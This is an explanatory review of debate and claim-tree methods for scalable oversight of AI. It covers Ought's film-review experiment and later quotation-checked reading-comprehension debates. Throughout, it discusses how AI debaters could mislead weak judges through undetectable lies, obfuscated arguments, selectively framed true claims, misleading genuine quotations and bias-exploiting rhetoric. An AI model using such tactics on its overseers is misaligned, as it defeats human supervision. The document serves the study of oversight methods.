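# Quality control for rebuttals in debate-based and tree-structured evaluation

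## What a rebuttal does in evidence-based evaluation

In debate-based evaluation methods, one party puts forward a claim, an opponent argues against it, and a judge who has heard both decides whether the claim is true. Much of the research on these methods comes from AI safety, because people supervising AI systems now often cannot check the systems' answers themselves. Tree-structured evaluation also uses opponents and judges, but it splits the case for a claim into small steps (a claim tree) that they can deal with separately. With either method, the judge can reach the wrong verdict if the opponent misses the flaw in a false claim or raises a mistaken but convincing objection to a true one.

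A house purchase can illustrate the parts of evidence-based evaluation. A buyer is considering an old house and has an eighty-page surveyor's report on it, but has no time to read the report and would only half understand it. The seller's agent has read it and tells the buyer that the roof is sound. That statement is the claim under test. A rival agent, who wants to sell the buyer the house next door instead, has read the same report and objects. Anything the rival offers against the claim, or against a step in its support, is a rebuttal. The buyer, who has to decide whether to believe the claim, is the judge.

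### Debate and consultancy

Questioning the seller's agent at length is a poor substitute for having the rival there, because the agent earns money by sounding convincing. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argue that a physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson will give lazy and incorrect answers. They expect the same from an AI system that knows more physics than any human and is rewarded according to human ratings.

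Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the design with two debaters and a judge as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to assess directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first agent then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because each agent has a reason to point out the weaknesses in the other's case. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their one experiment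 used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest player in 74.4% of games, and in 88.9% if the liar had to commit in advance to one wrong digit.

The theory behind the proposal assumes perfect play, including an opponent who never misses a flaw. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to lie in ways the opponent cannot refute. Debaters of equal strength may still have too much work to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 framework could require the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols that need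 far fewer. A related practical problem is the obfuscated argument, a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer unopposed. The comparison means little unless the consultant is wrong fairly often. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes running every question twice, once with the consultant on each side. In the 2023 experiment, people argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, and consultants who argued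 for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, the difference disappeared (78% after debate, 80% after consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying, which made consultancy easier to judge. But a debater also adds little without answering the other side, and judges gave the AI debaters only 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with their opponent's arguments, against 2.5 for the humans.

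*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a newer variant in which one model, the proposer, gives an answer and a second model, the critic, independently agrees or disagrees with it. The critic doesn't have to oppose an answer it judges correct, whereas the rival agent in the house example either cannot agree or would not choose to.

### The two errors

If the roof is rotten and the buyer accepts the claim that it is sound, that is a false positive. If the roof is sound and the buyer rejects the claim, that is a false negative. Precision and recall measure these errors over many claims. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that are accepted. Suppose the buyer hears 100 claims about houses, 60 of them true, and accepts 50, of which 45 are true. Precision is 45/50, or 90%, and recall is 45/60, or 75%.

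The buyer probably cares more about precision, since buying a house with a rotten roof is worse than missing a good one. Researchers in this field mostly share this preference. The research organisation Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews they had not read, and aimed first for high precision and then for recall. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* accepts many debates ending without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges do reach are right. When a judge must pick one of two answers, though, accepting the wrong one also means rejecting the right one. Experiments of this kind usually report plain accuracy.

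### What a rebuttal can attack

The rival agent can attack the claim itself, with evidence that the roof is not sound: on page 61 the surveyor recorded rot in two rafters. Or the rival can attack the inference. If the seller's agent argues that the roof must be sound because the owner retiled it in 2019, the rival can reply that builders sometimes lay new tiles over bad timber. This reply gives the buyer no reason to think that the timber is bad. It only removes a reason for thinking that it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the distinction to the philosopher John Pollock, who called evidence against the conclusion a rebutting defeater and a reason to doubt the inference an undercutting defeater. (Pollock's "rebutting" is thus narrower than "rebuttal" as researchers on debate use the word.)

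The remaining target is evidence quoted out of context. The seller's agent quotes the surveyor as saying "the covering is in good condition", and the rival points out that the surveyor was describing the garage. Formal models of argument include attacks on premises, which *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) calls undermining, alongside rebutting and undercutting. A misleading quotation fits that scheme a little awkwardly because the premise is literally true, in that the words are in the report. Software that checks quotations word for word against the source would accept this one.

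A rebuttal can show that a claim is false, or only that an argument for it is bad. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a roof is sound. A rival who points out rotten rafters gives the buyer a reason to walk away, whereas one who shows that the seller's argument about the tiles is bad leaves the state of the roof open. Some systems ignore this difference. Under a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim tree only if every step in it is valid, one invalid step leads to the claim being rejected even if it is true.

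Some slanted cases contain no false claim for a rebuttal to refute. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict does not determine the arguments that lead to it. Debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and how to order them. For example, a seller's agent may be right about the roof and still leave the buyer with a false impression of the plumbing.

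### How a rebuttal goes wrong

Suppose the roof really is rotten. The rival may overlook page 61 and talk about moss and a blocked gutter. The buyer rightly decides that neither matters much and accepts the claim, which is a false positive. Or the rival may find the rot but explain it in terms of purlins, wall plates and lateral thrust. The buyer has been shown the flaw but cannot follow the explanation and accepts the claim. This is also a false positive, but more searching would not have prevented it.

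Now suppose the roof is sound. The rival says a brown stain on the loft floor came from a roof leak, but it came from an old water tank. The buyer turns down a good house, which is a false negative. Someone needed to check the objection itself, since a more thorough or plainer-spoken rival would not have helped.

Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labeled each with its causes, often more than one. In 46% of them, the debater with the correct answer failed to present important evidence. In 38%, that debater made a clear argument that the judge missed. There were only about 25 such debates, so the percentages are rough, but both problems seem to be common. In 8%, presumably two debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. A bad objection can therefore help a false claim survive, as well as defeat a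 true one, if it makes the judge distrust the debater who raised it.

A judge may also fail to follow a good rebuttal because the other side is distracting. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write debates about detective stories, then rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance with jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. The facts of the story stayed the same. The verdicts of 369 human judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

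### What survival is worth

A judge's best evidence for a claim is often that an informed opponent tried to refute it and failed. Barnes and colleagues wrote this inference into their debate rules: if a debate ended before the round limit, the judge was to assume that no obvious objection the judge would have accepted remained against the unrefuted claims. Michael and colleagues suspect that their judges reasoned this way without being told to. Debaters used fewer quotations per round than consultants did, perhaps because an opponent's failure to refute a claim partly replaced quotations as evidence for it.

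Textbooks list "nobody has disproved it, so it is true" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate when treated as probabilistic arguments, and that the textbook examples are merely weak. The argument's strength depends on how likely a disproof was to turn up if the claim was false.

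In a hypothetical set of 200 claims, suppose that half are false and that no true claim receives a decisive rebuttal. All 100 true claims then survive, along with any false claims that the rebutters fail to refute.

| False claims that meet a decisive rebuttal | Claims that survive | False claims among them | Chance that a survivor is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 60% | 140 | 40 | 29% |
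| 40% | 160 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 0% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

If *r* is the share of false claims that meet a decisive rebuttal, the chance that a surviving claim is false is (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). Suppose a judge believes that the rebutters decisively rebut 90% of false claims, but they really rebut 40%. The judge expects about one in eleven surviving claims to be false, when the true figure is three in eight. The judge may not be able to detect this mistake from any individual debate, because a missing rebuttal looks the same whether the rebutter is good or poor.

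For a rebuttal to be decisive, the rebutter must find the flaw and the judge must follow the explanation. If rebutters find the flaw in 90% of false claims and the judge follows the explanation two times in three, 60% of false claims are decisively rebutted, and 29% of the claims that survive are false.

The assumption that true claims never fall is generous. If false objections bring down 20 of the 100 true claims, recall drops from 100% to 80%, and precision drops too. When rebutters bring down 90% of false claims, the survivors are 80 true claims and 10 false ones, so 11% of them are false instead of 9%. When rebutters bring down only 40%, the share is 43%. If objections brought down true claims as often as false ones, the judge would learn nothing from a claim's survival.

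### When the claim under test is a criticism

Some systems start from a criticism and test whether it holds. Suppose the buyer starts with the rival's complaint that the rafters are rotten and invites the seller's agent to answer it. The claim under test is now "the rafters are rotten", and the rebuttal comes from the side defending the house. A false positive is an invalid criticism that survives, which happens when the rafters are fine but the seller's agent fails to show it. The buyer then judges a good house too harshly. If the rafters are rotten and the agent explains the rot away with a plausible story, the buyer rejects a valid criticism, which is a false negative.

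Irving and colleagues had already observed that an objection can itself be flawed, and that somebody must point this out to the judge. Barnes and colleagues built this into their rules. A debater who faced an objection could concede it or challenge it. A challenged objection could become the topic of the next round, where one side defended it and the other attacked it. Whoever won that round won the debate, so a single invalid objection that survived could make a correct answer lose.

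## Ought's film-review experiment and the false claims that survived

Ought, a non-profit that studied how people might delegate complicated thinking to experts or machines, gave its rebutters far less freedom than the rival agent in the house example, which can object in any words. In an experiment Ought reported in January 2020, rebutters could answer a claim about a film review only by quoting the review. People filled every role, and the experiment used no machine learning. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, describes the goal as learning whether debate and related approaches to AI alignment are viable.

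### The game that came before

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a looser game that the organisation had been running since March of that year. A judge had to work out what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which a different judge had to pick the honest reply, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could lie about anything except which words appeared in the review and where, so judges could rely only on quotations.

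More than 60 people worked on Ought's experiments, for a combined total of over 150 hours a week, but some of the contests still became unmanageably large. In one, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months nobody had settled the original question. Ought tried having the two experts agree on a single branch to dispute, with each conceding the rest. It had hoped that participants would discover good ways of questioning the experts by playing, but many of the strategies they tried suited only the rules of this game. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, which could let the malicious expert win undeservedly, so Ought began giving the same task to several people and combining their answers. It acknowledged that it had not yet shown the approach to work reliably.

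One strategy on Ought's list was to have the experts write a complete hierarchical argument for each answer before any checking began. The claim trees in the 2020 experiment are similar. The builder finishes the argument before any judge sees it, so the tree can't keep growing while people argue over it.

### Building and judging a claim tree

For each tree, Ought picked one of Roger Ebert's film reviews at random. An expert read it and wrote a root claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, by writing subclaims supporting it and choosing quotations from the review to support each subclaim.

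A second expert, who had also read the review, attached rebuttals to the steps. A rebuttal could argue that the review did not support the root claim, that it did not support a subclaim, or that a supporting quotation was out of context. The rebutter could use only quotations, while the builder could write subclaims in ordinary prose. This restriction presumably carried over from the 2019 game, where quotations were the only thing an expert could not fake.

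Ought prepared each tree in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, so their answers showed how well people could guess. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the quotations and the root claim. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims supported the root claim. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, so a typical tree had one step for each of three subclaims and one for the root claim.

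Each judge saw only one step of the tree, without the review or the other steps. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the judge usually sees the whole exchange. Judges estimated the probability that a subclaim was true based on the quotations, or that a root claim was true assuming all its subclaims were. Those judging a root claim were not responsible for catching false subclaims, which other judges checked. Each judge also wrote an explanation.

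The steps contained very little text compared with a whole review, which might run to 5,000 characters. A depth-1 step had 200 characters of supporting quotation and 200 of rebuttal, each two or three lines of print. The final step of a depth-2 tree had up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal.

### From judgments to a verdict

At least four people judged each step, and Ought needed a way to turn their ratings into a yes or a no. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Ought's method puts the ratings in order and reads off a chosen percentile, interpolating between neighbours. Four ratings have three gaps between them, so the 25th percentile lies 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 of a gap above the lowest rating:

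10% + 0.75 × (20% − 10%) = 17.5%

A step counts as valid if this number is above a chosen threshold, so this one fails at a threshold of 50%. The plain average of the four ratings is 25%. A low percentile gives sceptical judges more weight than an average does, and Ought found that averaging would have let more false claims through.

The weakest-link rule then rejects the root claim if any step in the tree fails. If each sound step passes with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a tree of four sound steps passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the system rejects about a third of the true claims supported by such trees. For 90% of these trees to pass, each step would have to pass about 97.4% of the time. The steps of a real tree probably aren't independent, since a careful builder will tend to write several clear steps, so the actual loss may be smaller.

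Under a rule this strict, adding steps doesn't by itself improve precision. Suppose there are 100 true claims and 100 false ones, judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, and each false claim rests on one invalid step, which they pass half the time. If every tree has a single step, the system accepts 90 true claims and 50 false ones. With three more sound steps in every tree, it accepts about 66 true claims and 36 false ones. Recall drops from 90% to 66%, but precision stays at about 64% because the extra steps remove true and false claims in the same proportion.

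Precision improves only if splitting up the argument makes the invalid step easier to recognise. If judges passed that step 20% of the time instead of 50%, the four-step trees would let through about 15 false claims, and precision would rise to about 82%. A lot therefore depends on whether the person judging the invalid step can see what is wrong with it, and showing them is the rebutter's job. (Systems that combine numerical scores across an argument tree don't have the same all-or-nothing rule.)

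### How well the judges did

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

Judges who saw only the root claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median rating was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. Any success they had at other depths therefore came from the trees rather than from an ability to spot invented claims.

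Ought then looked, separately for each depth, for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True positives | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| False negatives | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False positives | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| True negatives | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
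| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

(The columns for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees, and the one for depth 2 to 49.)

Ten of the eleven claims the system accepted were true, though it missed more than half of the true ones. This precision may overstate how useful the system is, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The depth-0 judges had no evidence at all, yet suitable settings still gave them a precision of 100%, on two claims. Eleven claims is also a small sample, so even if the settings had been fixed in advance, ten right out of eleven would be compatible with a true precision of anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

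A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The depth-2 judges were right on nine more of the 49 trees than that. The results do not show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. The two differ by about one true claim and one false one, and Ought says it cannot tell them apart. If anything, the comparison gave depth 2 an advantage, because some judges there had more text to go on.

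The 1st percentile is also an odd setting because it is almost the same as the lowest rating. A typical depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgments, and a single rating well below 23% was usually enough to make the tree fail. Ought did not control how many people judged each step, and steps with more judges were more likely to receive a low rating.

Other settings gave quite different results. Precision was 60% both at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, where recall was 50%, and at the 50th percentile with a threshold of 75%, where recall was 25%. Suppose four judges rate a step at 25%, 70%, 85% and 90%. The step passes under both of these settings. Under a third setting that Ought reports, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29%, the single 25% rating makes the whole tree fail. That setting had a precision of 90%. Ought mapped every combination of percentile and threshold and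 found that few had high precision and accuracy.

Disagreement among the judges underlies this result, since their ratings of the same step varied widely. Judges also tended to believe claims. The average rating for most steps was above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Some true claims looked obviously true to everyone who judged them, but judges never unanimously found a false claim obviously false. The builders thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did, probably because the builders had read the review.

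The judges could still recognise some very bad steps. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims contained a step rated below 25%, compared with only one of the 24 trees for true claims. A threshold of 25% would have accepted 23 true claims and 16 false ones, for a precision of 59%. Raising the threshold to 50% also rejected trees with middling steps, but it removed true and false claims at nearly the same rate. That left 12 true claims and nine false ones, so precision stayed about the same.

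### Nine false claims

To find out why false claims got through, Ought re-examined individual trees, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false positives and 12 false negatives. With 12 true claims accepted, that gives a precision of 12/21, or 0.57. Elsewhere Ought reports 0.60 for the same setting, which would fit eight false positives, but a difference of one tree matters little here.

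Ought listed a tree under each cause that seemed to have contributed substantially to its error, so most trees appear under more than one cause.

| Cause | Trees, out of 9 | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence | 8 | Let rebutters make claims as well as quote; instruct and train judges better |
| Individual steps were too complex | 8 | More practice and feedback; simpler steps, which means larger trees |
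| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Let rebutters make claims as well as quote; train participants on figurative language |
| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 | Have several people review the root claim before anyone builds on it |
| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Quality control for rebuttals |

Seven of the nine trees had both overlooked evidence and complex steps, and for four of those seven Ought lists no other cause. The two trees with poorly chosen rebuttals also had complex steps and ambiguous evidence, so no false claim survived only because the rebutter picked the wrong quotation.

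The researchers classified their own trees, and someone else might have sorted the causes differently. It must often have been hard to tell whether the problem was a complex step or an overlooked gap in it. Still, poor choice of quotations was the least common cause, with two trees, while the two leading causes had eight each. More often, the rebutter had something to tell the judge but no quotation that would convey it. Ought's two worked examples show different ways this happened.

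### The high-school activists

One false root claim, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The builder supported it with two quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer used "kids" and "brats" to describe immature people in their twenties, but out of context the words suggest teenagers.

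Ought found this pattern in many claims and wrote it down in terms of probability. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the short supporting quotation and *t* the full text of the review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The claim seems probably true to someone who sees only the quotation, but reading the whole review shows that it is almost certainly false. The rebutter has read the whole review and has to convince the judge with 200 characters.

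Sometimes a higher limit on quotation length, of perhaps 300 characters, would have solved the problem. In other cases the relevant context was spread across the whole review. The review of the activist film made it clear in several places that the group were not schoolchildren, for instance by mentioning that one of them was a college graduate. But a judge who reads that line may reasonably still believe that most of the others are at school.

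To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the supporting quotation leaves a judge 80% confident in the false claim, which is odds of four to one, and the review contains five separate hints that would each halve the odds. A judge who saw all five would end at odds of one to eight, or about 11%. A judge who sees only the one the rebutter quotes is still at two to one, or 67%, so the step passes even though the rebutter had no better quotation to choose.

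### The film banned in China

Another false root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement distributed around the world despite a ban on the film in China. It rested on four subclaims, again in simplified form:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
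3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The first three are about politics and the fourth is about excitement, so they are easy to conflate. None of them shows that the reviewer was excited about the politics spreading. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history would reach people, but judges missed this difference and accepted the step.

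The rebutter only needed to tell them that nothing in the four subclaims showed gladness about the political statement in particular, but couldn't express this with a quotation. Quoting Ebert's praise for the film's artistry would hardly have refuted the claim, since a reviewer can be glad about both the art and the politics. Ebert was also unlikely to have written that he was indifferent to the spread of the film's political message, because reviewers don't usually list opinions they don't hold.

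The same difficulty arises for nearly all undercutting objections, which attack an inference and leave the conclusion open. Such an objection is a remark about an argument, and someone at Ought put this argument together long after the review came out, so the review could not contain a remark about it. A quotation can provide evidence against a claim or restore the context of another quotation, but it can seldom show that evidence is missing. Missing evidence was a cause in eight of the nine trees.

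In the activists example, the judge lacked facts from parts of the review that weren't on the screen. In the China example, everything necessary was on the screen, and an attentive judge could have found the gap by comparing the wording of the claim with that of the subclaims, but the judge needed somebody to say where to look.

The format may also have misled judges about what a weak rebuttal meant. An informed opponent's failure to refute a claim is much weaker evidence that the claim is true when the opponent can only quote, because the opponent may know of a decisive objection but be unable to make it. Judges who didn't allow for this would have accepted claims too readily, though Ought did not test whether judges reasoned this way.

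### The true claims that were lost

Twelve of the 24 true claims failed at the same setting. The most common cause, in six trees, was that the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. Ought gives the example of a paragraph in which a character called Ruth deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic near a man revving his engine to produce smoke, and has a novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence does, and a builder with 200 characters can't reproduce the effect.

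In five trees, the truth of the root claim was ambiguous. Builders' mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 errors: three trees did not give clear enough evidence, three had ambiguous or poorly defined claims, and three had subclaims that were more specific than necessary. Ought's remedies were using larger trees for the indirect evidence and having several people review the root claims and the trees.

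Misleading rebuttals do not appear among the causes, although the rebutters were supposed to undermine the trees for true claims as well. The limit to quotations may have guarded against them, because a rebutter who can only quote cannot invent a fact about the review and can at worst quote something out of context. If so, the limit protected true claims from bad objections but also blocked some good objections to false ones.

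The experiment can't confirm this, because judges never saw the supporting quotations without the rebuttals. They saw neither at depth 0 and both at depth 1. The improvement at depth 1 could therefore have come entirely from the supporting quotations, which might have looked weaker when the claim was false. For the same reason, the results don't show how many of the 16 false claims that judges correctly rejected at depth 1 were rejected because of a rebuttal.

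Eight of the 21 apparent errors may reflect questionable labels rather than mistakes by the judges. Each claim was labeled true or false based only on the opinion of the expert who wrote it. Ought considered the root claim not necessarily false in three of the nine false positives, and its truth ambiguous in five of the 12 false negatives.

### The remedies and what they would cost

Letting rebutters make claims is the most widely applicable remedy. Ought proposed it for both overlooked and ambiguous evidence, and each of the nine trees had at least one of those problems. Ought proposed quality control for rebuttals to address a cause that appeared in two trees, but did not say what that quality control would involve.

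It would probably help the China case most. "Nothing here shows that the reviewer was glad about the politics" is an objection that the judge can check against the step itself, without trusting the rebutter at all. The activists case is harder. If the rebutter writes that the review makes it clear these are adults, the judge has no way of checking, and a dishonest or careless rebutter could write the same thing about a film that really is set in a school. Ought seems to have had this in mind when it suggested that a rebuttal could be a claim with supporting quotations and a rebuttal of its own. The objection would then face the same kind of test as the claim it attacks. (Later text-based debates let both sides argue in their own words and use software to check the quotations.)

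Simplifying the steps has a drawback that Ought does not analyze. Simpler steps mean more of them, and under the weakest-link rule each added step is another chance for a true claim to fail. If sound steps pass 90% of the time, doubling a tree from four steps to eight lowers its chance of passing from 66% to 43%. Simplification helps only if it makes the individual judgments considerably more reliable.

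The problem would get worse with the deeper trees Ought hoped to use. It expected a depth-5 tree to settle a larger set of claims than a depth-2 tree could, and it eventually wanted to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. If each claim in a full depth-5 tree had three subclaims, the tree would have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. If judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, about three true claims in a million would survive. Judges would have to pass sound steps more than 99.9% of the time for 90% of true claims to survive, and the judges in this experiment often could not agree on a single step. Ought also imagined naive judges spot-checking an expert's argument, which would avoid judging every step. But a spot check works only if it includes the flawed step, so this approach would depend even more on a rebutter who can find that step and point to it.

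The least controversial proposal is to review root claims before anyone builds on them. This would do more to correct the answer key than to improve the judging, but without a reliable answer key it is hard to tell whether any of the other remedies has worked.

### Limits of the method

Ought lists many weaknesses in the experiment, some of which affect how well the error analysis applies to other settings. Whoever wrote a root claim also wrote its tree, and was told to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The writers were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study. The inferences were short because the trees were small. Independently chosen claims about longer texts might fail for other reasons.

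It is also unclear how well the experts argued each side. Ought notes that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, or bad at rebutting certain types of claim. Weak support for false claims would make the judges look more discerning than they are. Weak rebuttals would make them look less discerning, and would mean that the experts caused some of the failures attributed here to the format.

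Each judge was supposed to know only one step of a tree, but because the pool of judges was small, many saw several. Ought avoided this where it could, asked judges whether it had happened, and excluded the affected judgments when they said yes. It also adjusted the instructions slightly during the experiment, though it doubted that this changed the results. Ought suspected that the task was unclear to people, which would explain part of the disagreement, and suggested that a future experiment might begin with something easier, such as arguments about arithmetic.

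### After the experiment

Ought proposed these remedies but had not tested them. It had stopped running experiments of this kind at the end of 2019, before the report came out, and then built Elicit, a forecasting tool (Ought, 2020). In October 2020, Ought still listed debate and factored evaluation, its name for judging an argument in separate pieces, among "yet unproven approaches" (*Judgmental forecasting today*, 2020). Commenting on Evans's announcement of the film-review results, Wei Dai later asked whether this had been the final update, since the experiments did not seem very conclusive and the further ones Ought had discussed had not appeared.

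Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, described Elicit, which by then helped people search and summarise scientific papers, as the natural continuation of the studies with human participants. Language models could now do the small tasks, such as finding papers relevant to a subquestion or answering it from an abstract. The models still misrepresented their sources about 10% of the time, a rate Stuhlmüller called unacceptable. His list of possible remedies included debate and a procedure for generating ways a claim could be wrong and testing each one.

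## Text-based debates with checked quotations

Debates after Ought's quotation-only rebuttals also let both sides argue in their own words. Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In each debate, one side defends the correct answer to a question and the other defends a tempting wrong one. Both debaters have the whole story. In the experiments where debate helped, the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the extracts they revealed.

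### What the software checks

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debating language models a quotation tool. A debater marks the start and end of a quotation, and the tool searches the story for the same words. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds an exact match, and as unverified otherwise. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mostly people, highlighted genuine extracts in yellow.

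Checking quotations guards against invented evidence. Without these checks, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell. When they removed quotations from the debates, judges became less accurate. Labels that mark quotes as verified or unverified only work if the judge heeds them, and AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes anyway.

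A genuine quotation can still be used to support a bad inference. One QuALITY question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship as saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, then inferred that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters like their captives in good condition.

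Another writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers. A judge who cannot read the story has to take the writer's word for the first claim. The line about questioning the passengers is much better evidence, but the judge sees it only if a rebutter finds it. The writer who attacked the correct answer also offered genuine quotations, including one that compared the humans to snared rabbits. Quotation-checking software would pass all of these extracts, but it can't check whether a debater has left out the next paragraph or whether the conclusion follows from the quotation.

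### Two experiments in which debate did not help

The earliest of these experiments had no rebuttals. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in up to 500 characters and select one to three supporting extracts. The arguments for the two answers were independent of each other. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with the full story. They saw only the story in one condition, the story and the extracts in another, and the story, extracts and arguments in a third. They could click on an extract to go to its place in the story and look for missing context.

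Parrish and colleagues divided the questions into three groups, according to how they had picked the wrong answer. The extracts raised accuracy in every group, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers interpreted as no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

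*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody had answered them. The researchers paid professional writers to attack the existing arguments, with a bonus whenever a judge chose the writer's side. The sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% when they read the arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they saw only the extracts. A stronger incentive to abstain reduced errors to between 13% and 14% in both conditions. None of the differences between the conditions was statistically significant.

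The rebuttals don't seem to have been bad. The researchers read four of the stories and scored each rebuttal out of 10, according to whether they could think of a better one. Rebuttals supporting correct answers averaged 7.9, and those supporting wrong answers averaged 7.1. Around nine in ten clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. But the scale measures how well a writer used the available material, so a rebuttal could score highly without persuading anyone. For some questions, such as what a story's mood is, the researchers thought both answers were defensible, so there may be nothing to refute.

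### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues changed the setup by hiding the story from the judge and letting the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, so a debater could never be sure that a lie would go unanswered. Their 19 participants included 12 members of a university debating team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Khan and colleagues used models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. For each argument, the debater model wrote 16 candidates, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge.

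Parrish and colleagues had asked whether arguments add anything to a set of extracts. Both later teams compared debate with consultancy instead.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 68–72% | Extracts only: 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | Extracts only: 75% |
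| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 84% | Consultancy: 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | 88% | Consultancy: 78% |
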